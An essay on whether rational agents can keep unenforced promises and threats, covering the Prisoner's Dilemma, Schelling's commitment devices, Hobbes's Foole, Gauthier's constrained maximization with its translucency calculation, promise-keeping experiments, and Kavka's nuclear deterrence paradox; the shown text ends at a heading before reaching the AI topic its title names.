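# Whether rational agents can keep commitments that cannot be enforced, and what this means for delegating lethal force to AI systems

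## What it means to keep a commitment that nobody enforces

A commitment is a promise or a threat to act in a certain way later. Commitments are useful because other people respond to them in advance. A lender hands over money because the borrower has promised to repay it, and a government keeps its army at home because a neighbour has threatened to fight if it invades. But once the lender has handed over the money, or the army has invaded anyway, whoever made the commitment may gain nothing by keeping it. If the lender expects this, it will not lend, and if the government expects it, the threat will not keep its army at home. Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when two sides fail to agree because one of them will have a reason to break the agreement later.

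Courts and the wish to do business again give people reason to keep most commitments. The hard case is the unenforced commitment, a promise or threat whose breach brings no penalty from a third party, from future dealings or from a device. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether a rational person can keep one. Nuclear strategy revived the question, because carrying out a threat to retaliate may have no point once deterrence has failed. Automatic launch systems raise it again in a new form.

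### Two caps

The standard theory of rational choice assigns each outcome a number, its utility, according to how much the agent wants it, whether or not the want is selfish. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get an expected utility. The philosopher David Gauthier (1994) gives an example in *Assure and Threaten* in which one option brings 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while the other brings a certain 5. The theory recommends the gamble because its expected utility is 6.4. A straightforward maximizer is an agent that at each moment chooses the act with the highest expected utility from then on. Such an agent gives weight to a past promise only insofar as it affects future outcomes.

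Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the best-known model of a tempting breach in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with an interest in nuclear strategy. The name, and the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor, came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* has a version with caps that suits the subject of promises better. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would like best of all to end up with both caps, and least of all to end up with none. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give or to keep. On a scale from 0 to 1 the payoffs, Bill's first, might be these:

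| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Bill keeps | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 2/3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1/3 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better by 1/3 in both cases, so Bill doesn't need to predict what Rose will do. If he thinks she will give with probability p, keeping has an expected utility of 1/3 + 2p/3 and giving has 2p/3, a difference of 1/3 for any p. Game theorists say that keeping (in general, "defecting") dominates giving ("cooperating"). The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both keep and get 1/3 each, although each would have gotten 2/3 if both had given.

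The calculation assumes that p stays the same whatever Bill chooses. That assumption is doubtful if Rose can tell what sort of person Bill is and acts on it, and much of the later philosophical argument depends on this doubt.

A promise to swap doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table if there is no penalty for breaking it. Taking turns doesn't help either. If Rose hands over her cap first, Bill has both caps. He gets 1 if he keeps them and 2/3 if he completes the swap, so he keeps them. Rose knows his preferences and foresees this, so she never hands over her cap.

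### Reasoning from the last move

Rose is using backward induction. She works out what a rational player would do at the last move, treats that as fixed, and works back to the first. The same method applies to threats. Suppose one state, the attacker, can attack or hold off, and another, the defender, can retaliate or give way if attacked. If the attacker holds off, it gets 1 and the defender gets 2. If it attacks and the defender gives way, the attacker gets 2 and the defender gets 1. If the defender retaliates, both get 0.

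The defender announces that it will retaliate. If the attacker believes this, it expects 0 from attacking and 1 from holding off, so it holds off. It need not be certain, because attacking is worth less than 1 whenever the probability of retaliation is above one half. But once the attack has happened, the defender must choose between retaliating, which yields 0, and giving way, which yields 1. A straightforward maximizer gives way. An attacker that foresees this expects 2 and attacks. Game theorists call such a threat not credible, meaning that carrying it out would be irrational when the time came.

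The threat would have passed an older test, Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply to the other's. If the attacker plans to hold off and the defender plans to retaliate if attacked, neither can do better by changing plans. Retaliating would leave the defender worse off, but since nobody attacks, the defender never has to do it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that Nash equilibrium allows threats and promises nobody would carry out because it requires moves to be best only along the path the players actually take. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the plans to be best replies from every point the game could reach, including those it never does reach. The defender's plan fails this test because retaliating is not the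 best reply just after an attack.

Much of the game theory of the 1950s assumed that players could bind themselves to agreements, so the problem of keeping an unenforced commitment did not arise. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, attributes the later change in approach to the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Selten credited with raising the question of how people commit themselves to promises and threats.

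### What can hold an agent to its word

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the apparent paradox that an agent can gain by giving up options. In its example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, so the buyer can't credibly claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him. This makes his claim true, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

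The bet is a commitment device, which removes an agent's later options or penalizes breaking the commitment. A general uses another when he burns the bridges behind his own troops. Schelling pointed out that such devices have weaknesses. The other side must see and understand the device for it to work. Two parties may bind themselves to incompatible positions and reach no deal. The seller may also reopen the bargaining by offering the person who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer.

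Third parties are a more familiar source of enforcement. The "right" to be sued helps corporations borrow, because lenders can take them to court if they don't repay. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but no court will enforce that promise. The prisoner might have to commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

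Reputation and the prospect of further dealings can give an agent reason to keep a commitment even when no court enforces it. Without those incentives, only the agent's own disposition remains. Some agents may be disposed to do what they said they would do, even when they no longer gain from it and nobody can punish them for failing to. An unenforced commitment raises the question of whether a rational agent can have such a disposition and act on it.

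### Why repeated dealings count as enforcement

A good reputation belongs with fines and burnt bridges because it gives a person a self-interested reason to keep his word. Suppose Bill and Rose meet repeatedly to swap things, that after each meeting there is a probability d of another, and that each will permanently stop swapping with a partner who has cheated. If Bill cheats, he gains 1/3 today but loses 1/3 at every later meeting, when he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. The expected number of later meetings is d/(1 − d), which equals one when d is one half. If d is higher than that, Bill gets more by being honest. He is still a straightforward maximizer, and the prospect of losing future swaps deters him as a fine would.

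Without a later meeting, there is no penalty for defecting. If both players know that the tenth meeting is the last, they face the one-off game there, and both defect. At the ninth, they know that nothing they do can bring about cooperation at the tenth, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first.

Few people find this last argument convincing as a description of how anyone behaves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt it. In long games with a fixed end, people mostly cooperate until the final few rounds. A player who slightly doubts that the other is rational can have good reason to cooperate for a while. The argument also requires each player to expect defection at the next meeting even after a long unbroken run of cooperation. These are good reasons to distrust the reasoning that runs from the ninth meeting back to the first, but defection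 still dominates at the tenth, whatever the players did before.

Schelling suggested splitting a deal into instalments when the parties won't deal with each other again. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other does, can pay in small alternating sums, so that neither ever risks more than one payment. The last payment is then small, which may be enough in practice to make the arrangement work. But a strict backward reasoner would still withhold it, because no later payment depends on it.

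### Assurances and threats

When the time comes to act, an agent who promised to swap caps or threatened to retaliate would do better to break the commitment than keep it. Gauthier argues that the two cases differ in whether keeping the commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it.

Bill's promise is what Gauthier calls an assurance. If Rose believes it and hands over her cap, Bill ends with 2/3 by keeping his word, whereas with no promise he would have had 1/3. A threat runs the other way. Gauthier imagines two farms on one lane. The farmer at the far end stops sharing in the upkeep of the common stretch, calculating that the neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it go to ruin. If the threat fails and the neighbour carries it out, the neighbour has no usable lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone, and maintaining it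 alone is what would have happened with no threat. The two games above give the same pattern (the utilities in one row are not comparable with those in the other):

| What the agent gets | Never committed | Committed and kept it | Committed and broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance: Bill, after Rose has given | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Threat: the defender, after an attack | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the time an agent must decide whether to honour an assurance at a loss to itself, the assurance has already worked, because the other side has done its part. A threat, by contrast, has to be carried out only if it has failed. So an agent that honours an assurance can at least point out that the whole arrangement was worth having, even with the loss included, while an agent that carries out a failed threat cannot.

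The distinction is less clear when outcomes depend on chance. In Gauthier's gamble, an agent gets 8 from an exchange of help if luck is good, 0 if luck is bad, and 5 if there is no exchange. The partner gets 10 if its help is returned, 0 if it isn't, and 9 from staying out. If the agent promised to return the help only when luck was good, the partner could expect only 8 and would stay out, so the agent has to promise unconditionally. This promise is an assurance when made, because the agent can expect 6.4 from the exchange, compared with 5 without it. But one time in five, keeping the promise leaves the agent with 0, and it is then in the same position as the farmer whose threat failed, because it would have done better not to commit itself.

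### Hobbes and the Foole

In the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue against keeping one's word. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them. But since it is rational to seek one's own good, he asks whether injustice might sometimes be rational too, especially when the prize is large enough to put the winner beyond other people's power. Hobbes complains that by such reasoning "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue".

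Hobbes thinks a covenant is void when neither side has performed and no power stands over them. His question is about someone whose partner has already performed, or whom some power can force to perform. Bill is in the first of these two situations, since he has both caps in his hands.

He replies, first, that an act expected to ruin the agent is unreasonable even if he happens to profit from it, so a few lucky traitors don't show that treachery is reasonable. Second, without government, nobody survives alone, so people need confederates. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a confederacy only if the others make a mistake, and he cannot sensibly plan on that.

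This is shrewd advice, but it may not answer the Foole. In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger models the exchange as a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turn and observes that Hobbes changes the payoffs. In the caps game, if losing future allies lowers Bill's payoff by more than 1/3, keeping both caps is no longer his best move and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Zenzinger reports Gauthier's objection that a person who keeps faith in order to be trusted later "exhibits no real constraint". Such a person is a straightforward maximizer with a longer view than the Foole's. Zenzinger is not sure that this should trouble Hobbes, who could ask why the motive matters so long as people keep their covenants. Hobbes could add that human beings always need allies or a sovereign.

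That defence holds only as far as its premise does. The Foole, however, asked about a breach from which it is "impossible to receive hurt", and Hobbes can only reply that nobody could reasonably count on being in that position. Sometimes people can, such as when they retire, emigrate, or fight a war after which there will be no further dealings. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier’s Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer as political, since it relies on a powerful sovereign, and Gauthier's as moral, since it relies on people internalising the constraint. Gauthier attempts this moral answer with his constrained maximizer, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more. Uzan-Milofsky concludes that the attempt fails, because calculation alone cannot bring people to internalise a rule.

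### Dispositions that somebody else can choose

This argument fits human beings poorly. They cannot simply choose their character, others see their intentions only dimly, and they can reconsider an intention after forming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either of two players who can see each other's intentions should expect the other to carry one out "if there is benefit in ignoring it."

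Someone designing an agent can address this difficulty in advance. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats an agent as a computer program, which may allow other programs to read it. The agent's disposition is then a rule that the designer writes before the game begins, and the designer can consider which rule will do best against the likely opponents. If the program cannot revise the rule, the agent will follow it even when it would gain by breaking it. Other programs that can read the rule need not infer the agent's disposition from its past behaviour.

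Simple machines have long helped people bind themselves to commitments. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, and trucks with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm. He also advises anyone who makes a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out, since the other side will expect judgment to favour backing down. A machine that decides by a fixed rule leaves no such room, but its owner's preferences have not changed. The buyer's bet was useless as a commitment if the seller could reach the person who held it. Similarly, a programmed threat has little effect on an enemy who believes that its owner can and will switch it off at the last minute.

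## Two farmers with one harvest left

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither feels any kindness toward the other. The farmer whose corn ripens second won't help the first, because he expects nothing in return. The first farmer then doesn't help him either, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security", as Hume puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

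Real neighbours also have next year's harvest to think about, but Gauthier's example removes that consideration. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is selling his farm once the harvest is in and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. He is indifferent to his neighbour, and both of them know all of this.

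The payoffs from the caps example fit this story too, with harvesting alone worth 1/3 and harvesting together worth 2/3. Once the neighbour has helped, the seller is in the same position as Bill when he held both caps, and a straightforward maximizer would leave for Florida without helping in return. The neighbour foresees this, as Rose did, so both farmers harvest alone.

Gauthier rejects the reply that the seller is doing as well as a rational person in his position can, even though people who care about their neighbours or lie well would do better. Gauthier thinks this reply treats rationality as an incapacity. The seller is able to walk over to the other field. He only lacks a reason to, according to a theory of reasons that leaves him with a worse harvest by his own standards. Gauthier concludes that the theory is wrong about what reasons he has.

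### An agent that returns the help

Gauthier's alternative, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is the constrained maximizer. In Mintoff's account (*Rational Intention, Rational Action*, 1993), she estimates how likely the others are to cooperate and works out what she can expect if she cooperates too. She then compares this with what she would get if nobody cooperated, whereas a straightforward maximizer would compare it with what he could get by cheating. With the caps, if Rose thinks Bill will give with probability s, giving is worth 2s/3 to her and everyone keeping their caps is worth 1/3, so she gives whenever s is above one half. If she expects to meet a cheat, she keeps her cap. She also holds out for a reasonably fair share of the gains, because people who accept any deal soon get offered bad ones.

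The seller is in an easier position than Rose because he has already seen his neighbour working in his field. Returning the help leaves him with 2/3, more than the 1/3 he would have had if neither had helped, so as a constrained maximizer he returns it.

This departs from the standard theory. Gauthier insisted that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) points to a case where the two kinds of agent behave differently. In a series of exactly ten meetings, both constrained and straightforward maximizers may cooperate at first and punish cheating. At the tenth, only the constrained maximizer cooperates, provided she expects her partner to be another constrained maximizer. In McClennen's reading, her disposition lets her make deals from which others would exclude a known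 cheat.

The definition has a gap, however. Suppose two constrained maximizers meet and each can see exactly what the other is. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but neither can work out from this what to expect. Mintoff describes them as each waiting for the other to move. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed that people instead cooperate with anyone who has a separate trait, such as readiness to return help when moving second. Gauthier's farmers don't need this repair for their own exchange, because one harvest comes before the other. The neighbour can help first if she can see that the seller returns help.

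### How well the neighbour has to judge him

Whether the disposition benefits a farmer depends on how well others can see it. If they can't see it at all, it doesn't affect how they treat him, so he does best as a cheat. If they can see it perfectly, a cheat never gets help and ends with 1/3, while a constrained maximizer gets 2/3 whenever she meets another constrained maximizer. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili 2021) covers both cases and the one between them, which Gauthier called translucency. Others can then tell what a person is disposed to do "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

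In Gauthier's calculation for this case, people meet once, in pairs, and choose at the same time. Being exploited is worth 0 and exploiting someone is worth 1. Each person's payoff is u′ if both defect and u″ if both cooperate. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, q is the probability that she mistakes him for a constrained maximizer while he correctly recognises her as one.

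Both kinds can count on u′ unless something special happens. For a constrained maximizer there are two such events. With probability rp she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which raises her payoff from u′ to u″. With probability (1 − r)q a cheat deceives her, and her payoff falls from u′ to 0. Her expected utility is therefore

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer does better than u′ only by exploiting someone. He has a chance rq of doing so, and his payoff then rises from u′ to 1. He can expect

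u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constrained maximization is the better disposition if the first quantity is larger than the second. Taking u′ from both sides and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second is the cost of meeting cheats, and it grows quickly as honest people become scarce. With u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3 the first term is 2 and the second is 1/r − 1, so the whole condition is that p/q exceeds 1 + 1/r. The table shows what this means if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4:

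| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine tenths | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| one half | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| one third | 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| one tenth | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

People who are four times as likely to recognise another honest person as to be fooled by a cheat do well from their honesty if half the population is honest, but badly if most people are dishonest. If only a tenth are honest, they would do better to refuse every deal and get 0.33. Even when nearly everyone is honest, p has to be more than twice q for honesty to be worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a cheat and defects on someone who was cooperating.

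The farmers' case is simpler, since only the neighbour has to judge anyone. Suppose she helps with probability h if the seller would return the help, and with probability k if he would not. An honest seller can expect 1/3 + h/3 and a dishonest one 1/3 + 2k/3, so he does better by being honest if h is more than twice k. She might manage this with someone she has known for twenty years, but it would be much harder with a stranger.

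Gauthier advised people to get better at telling who is sincere. He held that constraint doesn't benefit someone who never learns to do this, and that the failure to learn is what is irrational. The advice is sound for the neighbour, although cheats have just as much reason to practise seeming sincere.

### The morning after the harvest

Suppose the seller has become a constrained maximizer, his neighbour has seen this, his barn is full, and her corn is now ripe. The formula shows at most that he was right to acquire his disposition. He still has to decide whether to help her harvest, and not helping is worth 1/3 more to him.

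In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that these are separate questions. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, because a person may have excellent reason to acquire a disposition that then causes him to do something he has no good reason to do. Gauthier answers a similar objector, who he says might be Parfit. The objector tells the seller to convince himself, if he can, that returning help is rational, so that he can promise sincerely and get his harvest in. But this belief will be false. Similarly, a patient may recover faster because she believes she is sure to recover, but believing it does not make it true.

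Gauthier rejects the comparison. A belief is judged against the facts, whatever method produced it, but he denies that single acts have any such independent standard. An agent wants her life to go well, so he assesses her way of deliberating by its effects, which include the options it opens up as well as the acts it selects. A farmer who reconsiders everything at each moment can never give a sincere assurance, because he can't sincerely promise to do what he believes he will have good reason not to do. If he instead limits his later deliberation to acts that fit with what he has promised, he can give that assurance and get a better harvest as a result. Gauthier concludes that this second way of deliberating is rational, and that an act is rational if it comes from rational deliberation. He adds the condition that the agent must expect to gain from making and keeping the commitment, as with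 an assurance. This rules out most threats, on which he had earlier taken a different view.

He tests this on a puzzle devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay a million dollars into your account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. By morning, drinking can't affect whether you were paid, so Kavka thought that it could not be rational. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

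Gauthier says that a rational person drinks the toxin. He asks what you would pay for a machine that tied you to a couch overnight and poured the toxin into your mouth at eight, if the scholar would accept that as proof. For a million dollars, most people would put up with the bad night as well as the illness. He argues that it must then be rational just to make up your mind to drink, which gets the same money without the night on the couch. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out the choice in dispute. Someone tied to a couch has no decision to make at eight o'clock, while someone who has only made up his mind must still choose whether to drink. He keeps the million dollars either way, and Gauthier has not yet given him a reason to drink.

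MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, presses this point by asking what the disposition could consist of. It might be a mechanism, such as a very strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the seller go to the field whether or not he wants to. Then it is odd to call his going voluntary or rational. Or it might be a change in what he wants, so that he now prefers to help people who share that preference. Then going is voluntary and rational, but he is maximizing in the ordinary way and there is no constraint. MacIntosh favours the second account, on which people rationally revise their aims. He also asks why the seller would keep his disposition. He acquired it because it would benefit him, and it already has. By the same reasoning, he should now drop it, if he can, before he is due in the field. One can reply that a disposition he would drop so easily would never have convinced the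 neighbour. MacIntosh accepts this and says it explains why people would want dispositions they can't get rid of, but it doesn't make the later act rational.

McClennen tries to avoid the choice between compulsion and changed tastes with what he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out, preferring each act when the time comes because it belongs to the plan. She would rank the outcomes as anyone else would if she ignored how they came about, with the free harvest at the top. But her preferences among her available acts depend on what has happened before, and she never acts against those preferences. McClennen therefore thinks "constrained maximizer" is a slightly misleading name for her. He knows that preferences that shift with context have a bad reputation because psychologists have documented many foolish ones, but he claims that some are useful and therefore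 rational.

That changes the disagreement with Parfit but doesn't settle it. A critic can grant that it is useful to have preferences of this kind and still ask whether their usefulness last week gives the seller a reason to act on them today. That question matters much less to the neighbour, who needs to know whether the seller will turn up. If he is the sort of man who does, her afternoon's work won't be wasted, even if Parfit is right that he has no good reason to come. The philosophical question matters to her only if Parfit's argument persuades the seller to stay home.

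### Fakes, rivals and other rational people

A farmer can exploit a neighbour who rewards honesty by pretending to be honest. A cheat who succeeds gets 1, while an honest farmer gets 2/3. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) places Gauthier among thinkers who supposed that people can reliably signal their dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or in some other way. Game theorists call this the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and that newspapers are full of examples of successful deceit.

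That complaint is fair against the version of the argument that assumes people are transparent, since nobody thinks they are. The translucent version is harder to dismiss because it already allows for deceit, which succeeds at rate q. Newspapers show that q is above zero, but not that it is more than half of p, or more than a third, and the result depends on thresholds like those. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier also limits his claim to people who can expect to do better by being sincere than by deceiving. In his example, the seller is a poor liar and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. The argument gives a gifted liar with a trusting neighbour no reason to be honest.

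Other critics ask why agents should have only two dispositions to choose from. Danielson proposed a rival, reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with those whose own cooperation depends on hers. Like a constrained maximizer, she gets 2/3 with her own kind and 1/3 with cheats. But when they meet someone who helps everybody, a constrained maximizer returns the help and gets 2/3, while a reciprocal cooperator takes the help without returning it and gets 1. Gauthier judged a disposition by how well an agent does by having it. By that test, reciprocal cooperation is better wherever there are unconditional helpers to exploit, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to derive ordinary morality from self-interest.

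However, Koons gives a reason to refuse to reward indiscriminate cooperators in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (1994). In his example, people are dividing the gains from a deal. Some hold out for a fair share, some accept anything better than no deal, and some demand the lion's share. Those who accept anything do well individually because they can deal with everyone, but they also let the greedy keep profiting and leave others to discourage greed by refusing unfair deals. Koons calls them free riders, and if enough people join them, hardly anyone has reason to keep refusing. His remedy is a stricter disposition, to deal only on fair terms and only with people who have that same disposition. Nobody gains by relaxing it when nearly everyone has it, but when few do, they lose deals by turning away decent people whose only fault is being less strict. Koons's remedy and Danielson's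 rival both suggest that no disposition is best in every population.

The remaining objection is that Gauthier's calculation treats r as a fixed number, and so takes other people's characters as given, when they are supposed to be rational people choosing their dispositions too. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to assume that others respond to one's choice of whether to cooperate but not to one's choice of disposition. He considers the reply that choosing a disposition is only a device for asking which disposition is rational to have, but doubts that this helps, since the value of having a disposition also depends on which dispositions others have. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) repairs the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and still finds that it suits a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. He concludes that two rational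 actors facing each other will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

Given the payoffs in the table, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a farmer who expects more than a third of the others to be constrained maximizers does best to be one too, and a farmer who expects fewer does best to be a cheat. If everybody expects honesty, or everybody expects cheating, the expectation will prove correct, so rationality alone doesn't settle which they get. A defender of Gauthier can fairly say that this improves on the standard theory, under which an honest population could not last at all. But a rational farmer still can't deduce his disposition from the payoffs alone. He also needs some idea of how many others in the district are constrained maximizers.

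### What people do when nobody can punish them

Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. He attributes this to habits from ordinary life, where people meet the same partners again and can punish cheats, rather than to a disposition to constraint. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had the Orma of East Africa play a game of contributing to a common pot. Her research assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, the custom by which villagers club together to build a school. The custom penalises people who give nothing, and the players may have been following it even though the game had no such penalty.

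If that is right, the habit should wear off as people learn that the laboratory is different, and it does. Binmore reports that when people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with a new partner each time, their behaviour comes close to the theoretical prediction after about ten rounds. Two independent surveys of experiments on contributing to a common good found that 90 percent of subjects end up giving nothing. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people are simply generous, but weaker evidence against Gauthier. A constrained maximizer would also stop cooperating if she couldn't see her partners and had learned from earlier rounds that most of them defect.

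A fairer test would let people assess each other first. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran one in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, then each played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. About 74 percent of the choices were cooperative. Of the people predicted to cooperate, 81 percent did. Of those predicted to defect, 57 percent did, compared with a defection rate of about 26 percent overall. So people are partly readable, or translucent, after only half an hour. In 2016 Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay also found that people predicted accurately after talking face to face, in games they had been told about beforehand.

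People may not be translucent enough, however. Those percentages imply that the players expected about 82 in every 100 people to cooperate, and that about 16 of those 82 defected. Since only 26 in 100 defected altogether, about six in ten defectors were mistaken for cooperators. About nine in ten cooperators were recognised as such. If one treats the cooperators as constrained maximizers, which is generous, p is about 0.8 and q is between 0.5 and 0.6. The ratio is then 1.5 at best, but at the payoffs of the caps, a population with 74 percent constrained maximizers needs a ratio of 2.4. On this rough estimate, honesty would be a losing policy among people who had known each other for half an hour, even if most of them were honest.

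But people may not know how well they can hide their intentions. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, explain cooperation by supposing that a player who thinks of defecting believes the other might notice, perhaps by sensing his guilt. They also cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. With the caps, a player should cooperate if he believes that deciding to defect would lower the chance that the other cooperates by more than one half. Capraro and Halpern show that this assumption reproduces many of the patterns found in experiments on this game and several others. Under it, even straightforward maximizers can cooperate, though some may do so because they overestimate how easily others can read them. The assumption gives the seller no reason to cooperate once his neighbour has finished her work, because his guilt can no longer affect what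 she does.

Christoph Vanberg's 2008 experiment comes closer to his situation. Pairs of people exchanged messages, often including promises, before chance picked one of each pair to decide whether to be generous to the other. In half the cases Vanberg then switched partners and told only the deciders, so a decider might now face someone who expected generosity because a different person had promised it. Deciders were more generous to people they had made promises to themselves than to people someone else had made promises to, although both groups expected just as much. If people kept promises because they hate to disappoint, they would have treated both groups equally well, so Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later varied how far the recipient of a promise could count on it, and found in 2017 that expectations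 matter too, with people keeping their promises more often when the recipient was relying on them more.

Both experiments explain promise-keeping by what people want when they act. This is MacIntosh's second account of the disposition, and it does not address Gauthier's harder case. If a seller's bad feelings about driving off would outweigh the 1/3 he stands to gain, he does best by staying for the second harvest, and a straightforward maximizer with the same feelings would stay too.

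## A nuclear threat that would be pointless to carry out

The retiring farmer already had his harvest in when his turn came to help his neighbour. A government that has threatened nuclear retaliation is in a worse position. It has to carry out its threat only if the threat has failed to prevent an attack, and by then retaliation can't save anybody. Yet the threat may have been its best chance of preventing the attack. In the 1980s philosophers used this case to test whether a rational agent can commit itself to an act just by intending it.

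### A nation that cannot bluff

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a superpower, nation N, whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack by its rival is a threat to retaliate. N is confident that the threat will work if N intends to carry it out, but fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. N also knows that if the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out humanity. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka's 1987 book, restates the case and adds sun-blocking ash and dust to the dangers.

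Kavka calls N's predicament a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent in this situation probably has to intend to harm innocent people if a terrible and unjust offence occurs, because nothing less is likely to prevent the offence, and this intention very probably would. The threatened harm is enormous, but not much greater than the harm the offence would cause. If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the threatened harm.

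The condition that bluffing won't work excludes most real cases. Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so a good liar can deter an attack without intending to retaliate. Kavka therefore expected few real Special Deterrent Situations, although he noted that strategists such as Herman Kahn often held that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender intends to retaliate.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, makes the case a problem about rationality by giving the superpower's leader a single aim, to minimize harm to everyone. She ranks peace first, an unanswered attack second, and an attack followed by retaliation last. The two powers will face each other like this only once, so retaliating can't deter a future enemy. Her threat is therefore an unenforced commitment, and her enemy knows her character well enough to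 detect a bluff.

### Right to intend and wrong to do

Most people believe that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle and explains its appeal with a would-be murderer whose intended victim dies of a heart attack before he can act. We think no better of the would-be murderer for that. The same seems true of conditional intentions. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly less bad if the neighbour never insults him again.

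By this principle, N's intention is wrong because retaliation would be wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny condemned nuclear deterrence on these grounds. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), he distinguishes two groups who defend possessing nuclear weapons. The first does so because some uses might be legitimate, while the second agrees that no use would be. Only the second group has to explain how it can be right to threaten something that it would always be wrong to do.

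Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumed that when a great deal is at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility. To make this acceptable to people who think some acts are always forbidden, he applied it only to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and only where the preventive step carries at most a small risk of leading to a forbidden act. Forming the intention to retaliate meets these conditions because it will very probably prevent the war.

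He thought the Wrongful Intentions Principle fails here because a deterrent intention has important effects even if nobody acts on it. Most intentions matter only because they lead to the intended act, but N's intention, if it succeeds, prevents the attack that would prompt retaliation. N's leaders need not want to retaliate. They want to have the intention because of its effect on the rival, and they accept some risk of carrying it out. The man who resolved to kill his neighbour was not trying to deter anyone.

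The argument depends heavily on that risk being small. If deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at some point in fifty years. Someone who expects a rivalry to last that long could accept all of Kavka's assumptions and still reject his conclusion about the intention.

### A million dollars for an intention

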